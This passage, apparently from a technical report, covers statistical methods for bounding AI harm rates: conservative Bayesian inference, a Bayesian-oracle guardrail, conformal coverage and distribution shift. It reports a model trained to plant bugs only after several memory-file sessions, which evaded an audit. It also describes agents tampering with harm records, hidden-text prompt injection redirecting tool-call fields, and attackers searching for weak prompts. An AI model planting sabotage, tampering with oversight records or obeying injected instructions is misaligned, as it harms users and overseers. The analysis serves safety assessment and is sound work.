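Most of the risk comes from the chance that the claim is wrong, as in the earlier calculation about Anthropic's arguments. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) point out in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that a stronger claim held with the same credence therefore hardly lowers the risk in early operation.

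#### Why it takes about 1,000 demands

In another example from the same paper, the assessors start with 80% credence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, the other 20% of their credence is on certain failure, so the expected failure probability before the system has operated is just over 20%.

A single success rules out certain failure. If the assessors kept the 20% there, the expected probability would drop to 1 in 100,000 after one demand, which would be absurd. Bishop and colleagues therefore look for the worst curve again after each amount of evidence. They prove that it always has two points, with 80% of the prior credence at y and 20% at some higher value z. After n demands without failure, Bayes' rule gives an expected failure probability of

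[0.8y(1 − y)^n + 0.2z(1 − z)^n] / [0.8(1 − y)^n + 0.2(1 − z)^n]

A system with a high z is dangerous but would probably have failed already, while one with a low z could easily have passed but does little harm. The worst value of z lies in between, as the table shows for 1,000 clean demands.

| Failure probability if the claim is false (z) | Chance of passing 1,000 demands at that rate | Credence afterwards that the claim is false | Expected failure probability on the next demand |
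|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.001% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 915 | 33% | 7.8% | 1 in 10,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 19% | 1 in 37,000 |

To find the worst case for any n, let w = n(z − y). This is the number of extra failures that a system with failure probability z would produce on average during the test. For small probabilities, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and the formula reduces to

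y + (1/n) × w/(1 + 4e^w)

The 4 is the prior odds on the claim, 80 to 20. The fraction w/(1 + 4e^w) is largest when w is about 1.08, where it equals 0.0845. The hardest possibility to exclude is therefore a system that should have failed about once during the test and got lucky. The worst expected failure probability is about

0.00001 + 0.0845/n

This falls to 1 in 10,000 when n = 0.0845/0.00009, or about 940, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini round to 1,000. Without the approximation, the calculation gives 5.6% after one success, 0.8% after ten and 0.085% after 100.

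With a uniform prior, it would take about 10,000 clean demands to bring the expected failure probability down to 1 in 10,000. The method needs fewer only because of the 80% credence in the claim. With 50% credence, the assessors would need about 3,100 demands, and with 99%, only 41. Because the method is conservative about everything except the credence the experts supply, it is important to know whether the 80% came from expert judgement or from a calculation over the whole safety argument, such as the one Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

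#### What else the assessors can add

However long the system runs without failure, the worst case never falls below 1 in 100,000, because the experts did not specify how their credence is spread below that value. They can lower the worst case by giving some credence to a failure probability of exactly zero. In one of the 2011 examples, an expert has 90% credence in a failure probability of at most 1 in 2,000. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst case is about 1 in 1,900. If the expert had put 50 of those 90 percentage points on zero, it would be about 1 in 5,400. This helps little with large language models, for which a belief in a zero failure probability is hard to defend.

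A backup claim, meaning a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one failed, helps protect a system's first users. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, suggests that safety analyses often contain material for one. Suppose the assessors are certain that the failure probability is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The expected probability of failure at the start then drops from 20% to about 1 in 4,800. But it still takes about 925 demands without a failure to reach 1 in 10,000, because by that stage the evidence has nearly ruled out anything worse than 1 in 1,000 even without the backup claim. A developer who wants to shorten the trial should instead look for better evidence for the main claim.

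The worst prior also depends on what the assessors want to claim. With a fixed prior, a single clean test supports a range of claims. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that conservative inference instead uses a different prior for each claim, so each claim needs its own number of tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt that the tests are independent. They state their credence that the tests are correlated, and the method finds the worst prior consistent with that credence.

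The calculation still assumes that the demands resemble those in real use and that the assessors notice every failure. It is fairly easy to recognise when a reactor's protection system fails to shut it down, but whether a chatbot's answer counts as harmful may depend on a grader's opinion. If graders missed failures, the clean record would be misleading.

### Bounding harm while the system runs

Conservative inference gives one figure for a whole system. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the risk of each action separately. Before an AI agent acts, a guardrail would compute an upper bound on the probability of harm in that situation and block the action if the bound was too high.

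The guardrail works with a list of theories about the world. Each theory gives probabilities for the observations so far and for harm from any proposed action. Bayes' rule turns the prior credence in each theory into a posterior. Suppose four theories remain, and the agent proposes an action.

| Theory | Credence after the data | Probability of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
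| B | 25% | 0.5% |
| C | 4.7% | 2% |
| D | 0.3% | 40% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by credence, is 0.41%. This is the ordinary Bayesian answer, but it is too low if theory C or D is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to a committee in which one unknown member is right and may be in the minority. Listening to the most worried member would be safe, but with a long list of theories some member will object to almost anything. They therefore listen only to the members whose theories are still plausible:

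1. Rank the theories from the most to the least credible.
2. Keep each theory whose credence is at least α times the total credence of that theory and all those above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain.

With α at 0.4%, theory D drops out and the bound is 2%.

The guarantee depends on the prior weight of the true theory, P*, which must be above zero. If α is less than δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound never falls below the true probability of harm for any action. The proof uses Ville's inequality, as do the betting tests. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior does not rise on average, so the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ × P* is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the true theory stays on the list, and the bound, which is the highest probability of harm given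 by any theory on the list, is at least as high as the true probability.

With a P* of 10% and a δ of 5%, α must be below 0.5%, so the 0.4% in the example qualifies. The observations don't have to be independent or come from an unchanging source.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that is easier to compute. It equals the largest product of credence and probability of harm, divided by δ × P*. In the example, theory B has the largest product, 0.125%. Dividing that by 0.005 gives a bound of 25%, compared with 2% from the ranked list. If the true theory began with a prior weight of one in a million, the largest product would be multiplied by 20 million, and the bound would usually be far above 100%.

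If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product directly, which would give a bound of 0.5% here. But this result holds only after "enough" observations, and the theorem doesn't specify how many.

Although the method starts from credences, its guarantee is a form of coverage. δ is the chance that the bound ever fails, across all the data that the true theory might produce. A supporter of coverage could accept this, except that someone must first judge P*, the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody can look up because nobody has identified that theory. A developer who chooses α is in effect asserting that the true theory is on the list and started with a weight above α/δ. If the true theory is not on the list, P* is zero and no value of α provides the guarantee.

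A small experiment shows how caution and usefulness trade off. The agent played a simulated slot machine with ten arms, whose average rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits. It began with equal credence in all 1,024 strings. A reward above a certain level blew up the machine and ended the game, so pursuing reward drew the agent towards danger. A 95% guarantee would require α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.005%.

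Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked very little and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the harm from actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

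A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a large total risk. Even a guardrail given the true string often let the agent die if it permitted a 10% chance of explosion per action. Over the game's maximum of 25 steps, a 10% risk at every step gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The learning system also needs accurate information about harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. The two agree until the recording fails, after which the data favour the theory about records. With a small enough α, both theories stay on the list until the first failure. If the true theory classes tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

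Bengio and colleagues don't yet have a practical guardrail for a large AI system. Calculating the posterior over realistic theories takes too much compute, as does searching them for a cautious one before every action, so they expect neural networks to approximate both. The proof covers exact posteriors, and a network's errors could push an estimate below the true risk. The errors may not be random either, because an agent that proposes many actions could learn which ones the network wrongly rates as safe.

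## Whether an average guarantee fits the case at hand

Much of the dispute over coverage and credence would disappear if a developer could adopt 95% credence in any bound from a method with 95% coverage. Philosophers have worked out when this step is sound, and AI systems often don't meet the condition.

### From frequency to belief

David Lewis proposed a rule for chances in 1980, which he called the Principal Principle. If you are sure that an event has a chance of x, your credence in the event should also be x:

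credence(A, given that the chance of A is x, and given E) = x

Here E is the rest of your evidence, and the rule holds only if E gives you no information about the event except through its chance. You should be 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads, but not after you have seen how it landed. Lewis called evidence such as seeing the result inadmissible.

Hans Reichenbach and Henry Kyburg studied a similar rule for frequencies, known as direct inference. If 95% of the members of a class have some property, and you know nothing that sets a particular member apart from the others, your credence that it has the property should be 95%. For a risk bound, the class is all uses of the procedure, and the property is giving a correct bound.

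A developer can usually meet this condition before a test but not always afterwards, which is why Shafer and Vovk's statistician might withdraw a bet after seeing the data.

### A 75% method that is never 75% reliable

*The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) gives a simple example. Someone takes two independent observations of an unknown number θ, each equally likely to be θ + 1 or θ − 1. The usual procedure estimates θ as the midpoint of the two observations if they differ, and as their shared value minus 1 if they agree.

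The observations differ half the time, and the midpoint is then certain to be θ. They agree the other half of the time, and the answer is then right in half of cases. The coverage is therefore

1/2 × 100% + 1/2 × 50% = 75%

If the observations are 6 and 8, θ must be 7. If both are 8, θ is equally likely to be 7 or 9, unless you know something else about it. Nobody who has seen the observations should have 75% credence in the answer in either case, even though the procedure is right 75% of the time.

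The gap can also be a matter of degree. In an example by B. L. Welch that *The Bayesian Way* (2025) discusses, the two observations are equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of θ. An interval that extends 0.39 on either side of their midpoint contains θ 95% of the time. It is certain to contain θ if the observations are more than about 0.22 apart, but does so only 78% of the time if they almost coincide.

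*Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) calls a feature of the data relevant if it shifts the coverage in the same direction whatever the true value is. Someone who ignores a relevant feature and bets at the average rate will lose money to people who notice it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, no relevant feature remains if the confidence calculation uses all the information in the data. The confidence level can then serve as a fair betting price for the particular interval computed from those data.

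By this definition, a clean test of 520 prompts is not a relevant feature. After a clean test, the 0.57% bound is certainly right if the true harm rate is 0.57% or less and certainly wrong if it is higher, so whether the clean result raises or lowers the bound's chance of being right depends on the unknown rate. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires a continuous measurement and the tester has a count. It also applies only to the information in the data, so a developer that knows how its earlier models performed still needs a prior to use that knowledge.

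Supporters of coverage don't have to report the 75%. *67 Years of Cox’s (1958) Chestnut* (2025), an excerpt from Mayo's book, argues that frequentists have good reasons of their own to condition on such features. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, describes an employee who receives a measuring instrument at random each day. New instruments have an error variance of 1 and old ones 3, and the employee knows which type has arrived. Reporting the average variance of 2 every day would be unreasonable. A report of 1 or 3 is still a long-run average, taken only over the days with that type of instrument.

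Deciding how much of the data to condition on is harder. Berger and Wolpert find it strange to notice that the data belong to some group and then ignore everything else about them. Yet conditioning on everything leaves a single data set, for which the answer is either right or wrong. They conclude that statisticians should use Bayesian methods. Jack Kiefer's alternative was to divide the possible results into groups beforehand and report the coverage for whichever group occurred. A developer that chose its groups after seeing the results could report the group's coverage when it was high and the overall average when it was not.

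### Easy and hard messages

Suppose the company that sorts chatbot messages into five categories has calibrated its prediction sets for 90% coverage. Four fifths of its messages are easy, and the rest are hard because they use slang or code words. If the sets contain the true category for every easy message and for half of the hard ones, the coverage is

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but anyone who can recognise a hard message should have only 50% credence in its set. People who want help with a weapon may well disguise their requests, in which case the average says little about the messages the company most wants to catch. (The average also depends on the mix, as Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, explain, and would fall to 75% if half the messages were hard.)

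Choosing a threshold that reaches 90% coverage with 95% confidence doesn't solve this problem, because guarantees of this type still average over the new cases (*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, 2025).

### The reference class problem

A message can be grouped by its language, length, topic or sender, and the method may have a different error rate for each group. Direct inference takes the probability for a single case from the frequency in one such group, called the reference class, so different classes give different answers. This is why the two incident rates calculated from Anthropic's transcripts, one in 47,000 and one in about 120 million, differed.

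Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrower classes describe the case better but contain fewer examples. Suppose the company checks 1,000 prediction sets and wants a credence for a hard message in Welsh. The sets for hard Welsh messages match the case best, but there may be too few of them for reliable statistics.

| Reference class | Sets that contained the true category | 95% confidence interval for coverage |
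|---|---|---|
| All messages | 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |
| Hard messages | 100 of 200 | 43% to 57% |
| Hard messages in Welsh | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |

Kyburg's rule is to compare the intervals. The interval for hard messages conflicts with the interval for all messages, so the narrower class should take precedence. The interval for hard messages in Welsh is so wide that it contains the one for hard messages, so the company should keep the more precise figure and expect coverage of 43% to 57%. The rule is sensible, but it only works for classes that somebody has thought to check. If nobody has separated the hard messages from the easy ones, the company will use 90%.

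### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

The problem would go away if a method had 90% coverage for each input. Coverage averaged over all cases is called marginal, and coverage for a given kind of case is called conditional. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

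*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) and work by Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every input under every data distribution. If the answer is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, a method with this guarantee must produce prediction intervals of infinite expected length. If the answer is one of five categories, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every input must include at least 4.5 categories on average. These results apply to inputs that have no chance of recurring exactly, which is nearly true of long messages.

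The proof compares two situations that the company can't tell apart:

1. Suppose that, for some range of messages, the method leaves "weapons" out of the set more than 10% of the time.
2. Narrow the range until the company's labelled data almost certainly contain nothing from it. If the range makes up one in a million messages, 1,000 labelled cases will all fall outside it 99.9% of the time.
3. Imagine a second situation that is identical, except that every message in this range is really about weapons.
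4. The labelled data will almost certainly be the same in both situations, so the method will produce the same sets. In the second situation, those sets leave out the true category more than 10% of the time, which breaks the guarantee.

The guarantee has to hold in both situations, so the method can't leave out "weapons" that often in the first situation. The same argument applies to the other four categories, so any method with the guarantee must return at least 4.5 categories on average. The earlier procedure, which ignores the message and returns all five categories nine times in ten, meets the guarantee with exactly that average.

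The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) explains that a statistician can avoid this result by knowing the true distribution or by adopting a subjective one, as Bayesians do. For example, the company could assume that similar messages usually belong to the same category, which would rule out the second situation. Lei and Wasserman show that, if the data vary smoothly enough, coverage for each input can approach the target as the amount of data grows. A useful probability for one new message therefore always depends on an assumption about how it relates to the others. This favours the credence view, since judgement is unavoidable, but a Bayesian's probability for the message is only as good as the assumption behind it.

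### Guarantees for groups

Barber and colleagues consider the more modest goal of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. A company can achieve this by aiming for 99% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fall in one group that makes up a tenth of messages, the error rate in that group is at most 1%/0.1, or 10%. But 99% sets may be far larger than 90% sets, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group of that size.

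The company can improve on the average guarantee by choosing a few groups in advance and computing a separate threshold for each from that group's calibration cases. The usual proof of coverage then applies within each group, and the sets are larger for hard messages and smaller for easy ones.

Vovk tested this on 4,601 emails, with a target error rate of 5%. With a single threshold, the prediction sets were wrong for 3.64% of ordinary emails and 9.06% of spam, averaged over eight random splits of the data. When he calibrated the two labels separately, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%. The sets became only slightly less precise, as the share that contained both labels rose from 0.41% to 1.15%.

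Nobody knows whether a new message is spam until after the prediction, so a guarantee for each label doesn't give the right credence for a particular set. It limits the share of spam the method misclassifies, which is useful for other purposes. A credence has to use features people can see at the time. In the experiment with a single threshold, the sets were wrong for 6.70% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% of messages with many, so a reader who counted the dollar signs would have had good reason to hold a credence other than 5% that a set was wrong.

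Each group also needs enough calibration cases. Vovk suggests avoiding categories with fewer than about 100, so 20 groups would require around 2,000 cases even if they were of equal size. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use whichever threshold gives the largest set. This approach fails if the groups are too flexible for the amount of data. For instance, the company might represent each message as a list of 4,096 numbers and want coverage within every sufficiently large neighbourhood of similar messages. With 2,000 labelled cases, no method that relies on exchangeability alone could do much better than setting a far stricter overall target.

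*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other compromises. One is to choose a weighting of the inputs and require the weighted average coverage to meet the target. A weighting that counts only one group gives a guarantee for that group.

### Rare fields in an agent's tool calls

An AI agent's tool call, such as an instruction to send an email, has several fields. If the agent has read a web page, some text from the page may properly appear in the body of the email, but hidden text on the page should not determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) counts a violation when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the safeguard allows it.

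They show how an overall limit can hide a problem in a rare type of field. If a type makes up a share p of all fields, and the overall violation rate is at most α, the rate for that type can be as high as

α / p

If all the violations fall on one type of field, the violation rate for that type equals the overall rate divided by the type's share of all fields. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of the fields in the paper's data. A 1% overall limit would therefore permit violations in about 8% of them. To guarantee 1% for these fields from the overall rate alone, a developer would have to lower the overall limit to 0.12%, by the same calculation that turned 90% coverage into 99%.

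A safeguard with a 10% limit on its overall violation rate had a rate of only 2.9% when tested on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that use hidden instructions. But it allowed every attacked field of this type. A reader who saw only the overall rate would have thought the safeguard was working well.

Rahman and colleagues instead use conformal risk control with a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% target, violation rates in recipient and account fields ranged from 0.0% to 0.3% across six language models, but the agents scored only 9.4% to 14.9% on the measure of useful work. One method with a single threshold scored as high as 43.0% but allowed violations in up to 21.2% of these fields. The detector in this comparison could check each field against the attacker's actual goal, so a detector in real use would probably do worse.

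Some field types were too rare for a guarantee of their own. A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration fields, and password and other credential types had between 0 and 22. The method combines such types into one high-risk group, which brings back the averaging that separate thresholds were supposed to remove.

Even the rate for one type of field averages over attacked and unattacked fields. If attackers target 1% of recipient fields, the violation rate can't exceed 1% even if every attack succeeds. Rahman and colleagues therefore also report the rate among attacked fields, which is more useful to someone who suspects an attack is under way.

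### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

Snell and Griffiths try to join the two views by turning the conformal calculation into a statement about the calibration set the developer actually has. They use Bayesian quadrature, which estimates the area under a curve from its height at only a few points. You start with credences about the shape of the curve and update them on the known heights.

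Here the curve shows the losses of all possible cases, sorted from lowest to highest, and the area under it is the average loss. The calibration losses give its height at n points, but nobody knows exactly how far along the curve those points lie. Snell and Griffiths deal with the two unknowns separately:

1. They assume the worst about the curve between the points. In each gap, the loss is as high as at the next point, and in the last gap it is the largest possible loss, B.
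2. They use a known result about the widths of the gaps. If the cases are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the n + 1 widths behave like the pieces of a stick broken at n random places, whatever the distribution is.

The upper bound on the average loss is then

L⁺ = U₁ℓ₁ + U₂ℓ₂ + … + Uₙℓₙ + Uₙ₊₁B

where the ℓs are the sorted losses and the Us are the random widths. Each width averages 1/(n + 1), which is why the mean of L⁺ matches the left-hand side of the conformal risk control rule.

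The full distribution of L⁺ can distinguish data sets that conformal risk control treats alike. Suppose one chatbot answers 199 questions and gets 9 wrong, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. Another gives 199 slightly wrong answers, each with a loss of 9/199. Both have a total loss of 9, so both just meet a 5% target under conformal risk control. But L⁺ gives a 76% probability that the average loss is at most 6% for the first chatbot, and 95.5% for the second, whose losses are much more consistent.

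Snell and Griffiths compared their method with conformal risk control in two experiments of 10,000 random trials each. They required a 95% probability that the average loss was within the target. In a simulation with 10 calibration cases and a target of 40%, the threshold set by conformal risk control had a loss above the target in 20.92% of trials, compared with 0.11% for their method. Their method was very conservative here, with an average loss of 17.6%, compared with 33.6% for conformal risk control.

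The other experiment used photographs that contain several kinds of object, with 1,000 calibration images in each trial.

| Method | Trials in which the loss exceeded the target | Average number of labels in a set |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, with Hoeffding's inequality | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Bayesian quadrature | 5.11% | 3.04 |

Bayesian quadrature came close to the intended 5% failure rate with only slightly larger sets than conformal risk control. The comparison with risk-controlling prediction sets is less informative, because those sets would have been smaller with a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. The experiments also judge a Bayesian method by its failure rate over repeated trials, the standard that supporters of coverage would use.

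The method still faces the problem of direct inference. The result about gap widths describes what happens over many calibration sets, and Snell and Griffiths apply it to one set after seeing its losses. This is sound only if there is no reason, such as earlier evidence of a higher error rate, to think that the set's losses were unusually low by chance.

Snell and Griffiths quote E. T. Jaynes on an astronaut about to leave for Mars. The astronaut would take little comfort from 95% confidence about the average life of an imaginary population of similar vehicles, and would rather have a 95% probability that the vehicle making the trip will last. Snell and Griffiths' method removes the average over imaginary calibration sets, but it still gives the average loss over all new cases, so a user with a hard question has much the same problem as the astronaut.

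A conformal score built from a Bayesian model's probabilities does distinguish between inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates add that, under certain technical conditions, the resulting sets are the best by Bayesian standards among all sets with the same coverage. But the coverage guarantee is still an average, and any difference in confidence between questions depends on the model.

### How people use prediction sets

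A guarantee can also affect decisions in ways that its mathematical meaning doesn't capture. In a March 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman described an experiment in which people labelled images, most of them with help from a computer vision model. Some saw the model's top answer with its probability, some saw the top ten answers with their probabilities, some saw a conformal prediction set with 95% coverage, and the rest had no help.

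When the images came from the same source as the model's training data, prediction sets gave people little advantage over the other two displays, and for some types of image they reduced accuracy. The sets contained about 11 labels on average for easy images and 30 for hard ones. When the researchers altered the images so that they no longer resembled the training data, people with prediction sets were slightly more accurate than people with either other display, even though the average set grew to about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones.

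The altered images no longer met the conditions for the 95% guarantee, but the sets helped most on these images. Hullman suggests that a measure of uncertainty with a misleading guarantee may still be useful if it leads people to consider more possibilities. She qualifies this because coverage fell less on the altered images than the accuracy of the model's top answer, and a developer may not know in advance whether that will happen.

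## Whether deployment resembles testing

A company that releases a chatbot has to judge whether next month's messages will resemble its test set, because it can't mix them into that set in advance. A confidence bound and a credence based on the same test count both depend on that judgement.

### What a test must share with real use

Exchangeability covers everything that affects the result of a case, including parts of the system that testers may not think of as data. If test cases and cases from later use are exchangeable, then once their records are mixed and the dates removed, nobody can do better than chance at picking out the later ones.

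Test prompts therefore have to come from the same source as deployment prompts. Test writers often start from a list of known harms and write short requests, whereas users paste in long documents, switch languages and continue old conversations. Testers also have to behave like users. A tester sends each prompt a fixed number of times, but a user who meets a refusal can rephrase the request until something works, so later prompts depend on earlier answers. Even real use by one group may not represent use by another. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed a model called Claude Mythos Preview, relied heavily on monitored use by the company's own staff and conceded that such use may be less diverse and less adversarial than other tests.

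The model also has to stay the same. Developers release new versions every few months, and a new version can be better in one respect and worse in another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely to ignore explicit constraints. A harm rate measured on one version could be too high or too low for the next.

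A test measures the model together with its tools and safeguards, so a new tool can invalidate the result. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to plant bugs in code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, its main set of tests for misaligned behaviour, did not detect the problem. Anthropic noted that such a model would do no harm in the company's current internal use, but might start to if staff adopted a new tool. (Its monitoring of the model's actions did catch the behaviour.)

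A system may have fewer safeguards in testing than in deployment, or more. In the security tests where Claude broke into outside systems, the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A failure rate from those tests applies to a system without the protections that a released model would have. The reverse was true for the contractors whose traffic bypassed the bioweapon filters, because a test with the filters on would have measured a safer system than the one they used.

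The grader has to apply the same standard during calibration and monitoring. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of 1,600 summaries with the average rating from three people. On fluency, GPT-4o mini was off by an average of 1.98 points on a five-point scale, and a model from DeepSeek by 1.55. If a developer calibrates with one grader and monitors with another, the measured loss can change even if the answers don't.

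Finally, a coverage guarantee holds only if nobody selects cases after seeing the results. Suppose a model gives 5 harmful outputs on 520 prompts, so the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs is about 2.0%. If the developer then drops those five prompts as unrealistic, the remaining 515 give a bound of 0.58%, which has no coverage guarantee. Selection can also make a model look worse. In an audit published in July 2026, Anthropic looked for set-ups that would make models fail, and warned that differences between models might partly reflect how well the search had gone for each. Although useful for finding failures, a search like this is a poor way to estimate how often they happen.

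### Five kinds of shift

A deployment shift is any difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. Classifying shifts by what changes is useful.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The mix of inputs, while each input keeps its correct answer and gets the same response | A chatbot tested in English gains users who write in Welsh |
| Labels | The mix of correct answers, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same | A wave of scams raises the share of messages about fraud |
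| Response | The model's response to the same input | The developer updates the model or its instructions |
| Attack | Somebody picks inputs because the model fails on them | A user finds a wording that gets past refusals |
| Feedback | The system's own behaviour changes later cases, or the people who check them | Reviewers stop reading the output of a reliable model |

A label shift is easy to overlook because each case still looks familiar. With Vovk's single threshold, the error rate was about 9% on spam but under 4% on ordinary email. If spam grew to 90% of all email, the overall error rate would rise to about 8.5%, although neither kind of email had changed.

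Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested shifts in both inputs and labels. They trained five neural networks to spot tumours in tissue images from three clinics, and calibrated prediction sets on 1,000 images, repeating the calibration ten times for each network. Coverage met the target on new images from the same clinics. It fell short on images from two other clinics, and also on images from the original clinics after the researchers changed the proportion with tumours. The networks were 97.6% accurate in the familiar clinics, so high accuracy in testing did not protect the guarantee. (Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it there.)

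In a second task, with seven skin conditions, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for the other six, including melanoma. A clinic where melanoma makes up a larger share of cases than in the calibration set would therefore get coverage below the target.

A good record can make a system riskier by leading people to supervise it less. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment risk. Staff had found it reliable, so they used it more widely, with more permissions and less supervision. In February, Anthropic had reported that employees who approved Claude's commands were not very cautious, probably because almost none of the commands they reviewed were malicious. Suppose a model makes a harmful change in one task in 1,000 and reviewers catch 90% of these changes, so that one task in 10,000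 causes harm. If a long clean record makes the reviewers careless and they catch only half, the rate of harm becomes five times as high, even though the model and the tasks are the same.

### How much a small difference can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. If a method keeps the expected loss at or below α on cases like those in the test, and losses lie between 0 and 1, then

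risk after the shift ≤ α + total variation distance

The proof pairs each deployment case with a test case. If the distance is 1%, 99% of the pairs can consist of two identical cases. The deployment risk can exceed the test risk only through the other 1%, where the loss is at most 1.

With a target of 1 in 10,000 and a distance of 1%, the bound is

0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101

or about 1%, roughly 100 times the target. The risk really can rise that far. Suppose 99% of traffic resembles the test, and the other 1% comes from a new feature on which the model always causes harm. The overall rate is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, which also rounds to 0.0101.

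The same 1% shift would raise the error rate of a 90% prediction set from 10% to at most 11%, which few users would notice. Such shifts matter far more for claims about rare harms. The bound guarantees that a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 will at most double only if the distance between testing and deployment is no more than 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a developer would have to inspect about 30,000 deployment cases without finding a new kind of case to be 95% confident that new kinds are that rare. The developer would also have to be able to recognise a new kind when it appeared.

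The bound describes the worst case, and many shifts leave the risk unchanged or lower it. If the developer knows that no case becomes more than k times as common in deployment as in the test, there is a tighter limit of k times the test risk. For a product whose users change slowly, k might be 2 or 3, but an attacker can make k enormous.

### An attacker who finds the weak prompts

Suppose that 1% of the prompts in a pool produce harmful output half the time, and the rest never do. A test on randomly chosen prompts shows a harm rate of 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. An attacker who has found the 1% and sends only those prompts gets harmful output 50% of the time. The risk is 100 times as high because each of those prompts is 100 times as common in the attacker's traffic as in the test.

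Finding a weak prompt isn't hard at these rates. An attacker who draws prompts at random from the pool succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, and has a 95% chance of at least one success in about 600. The attacker can then reuse or publish the prompt that worked. If weak prompts sent by attackers grew to 2% of all traffic, and the rest still resembled the test, the overall harm rate would triple to about 1.5%.

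A larger random test would measure the 0.5% more precisely without bringing it closer to 50%. Bayesians face the same difficulty if they treat the attacker's prompts as exchangeable with the test prompts. They can drop that assumption and form a credence about how likely attackers are to find the weak prompts, but a count of harmful outputs from a random test helps little with that. Tests in which skilled people try to break the system are more relevant, though the result depends on how those people compare with future attackers.

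### When other agents agree on a wrong answer

A model can respond differently to the same question. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) showed this with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. The researchers calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage while each model answered alone, then repeated the questions alongside an invented conversation in which other models stated their answers.

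When all the other models gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. In one of the three runs, this pressure removed the correct answer from the set for 19.8% of questions and added it for 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points. But coverage rose to about 94% when the other models disagreed among themselves or all gave the correct answer.

Pressure affected some models much more than others. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. A model's confidence when working alone did not predict how much pressure would affect it. Qwen and Gemma both gave the correct answer an average probability of about 75% when working alone, but under pressure Qwen's fell by 75 points and Gemma's by 15.

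The headline figure assumes that every question is attacked. Hu and Su also simulated a narrower attack on a system that averaged the four models' probabilities. The attacker targeted only the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so a developer who monitored only the overall figure could easily mistake this for a minor problem. Because the attack changed a tenth of the cases, the total variation bound would have allowed overall coverage to fall by up to 10 points.

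A system can also use prediction sets to decide when to act without human approval. In one design, the system acts if the set contains a single answer and otherwise asks a person. When pressure changed the averaged system's top answer from right to wrong, that system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the figure was 71%.

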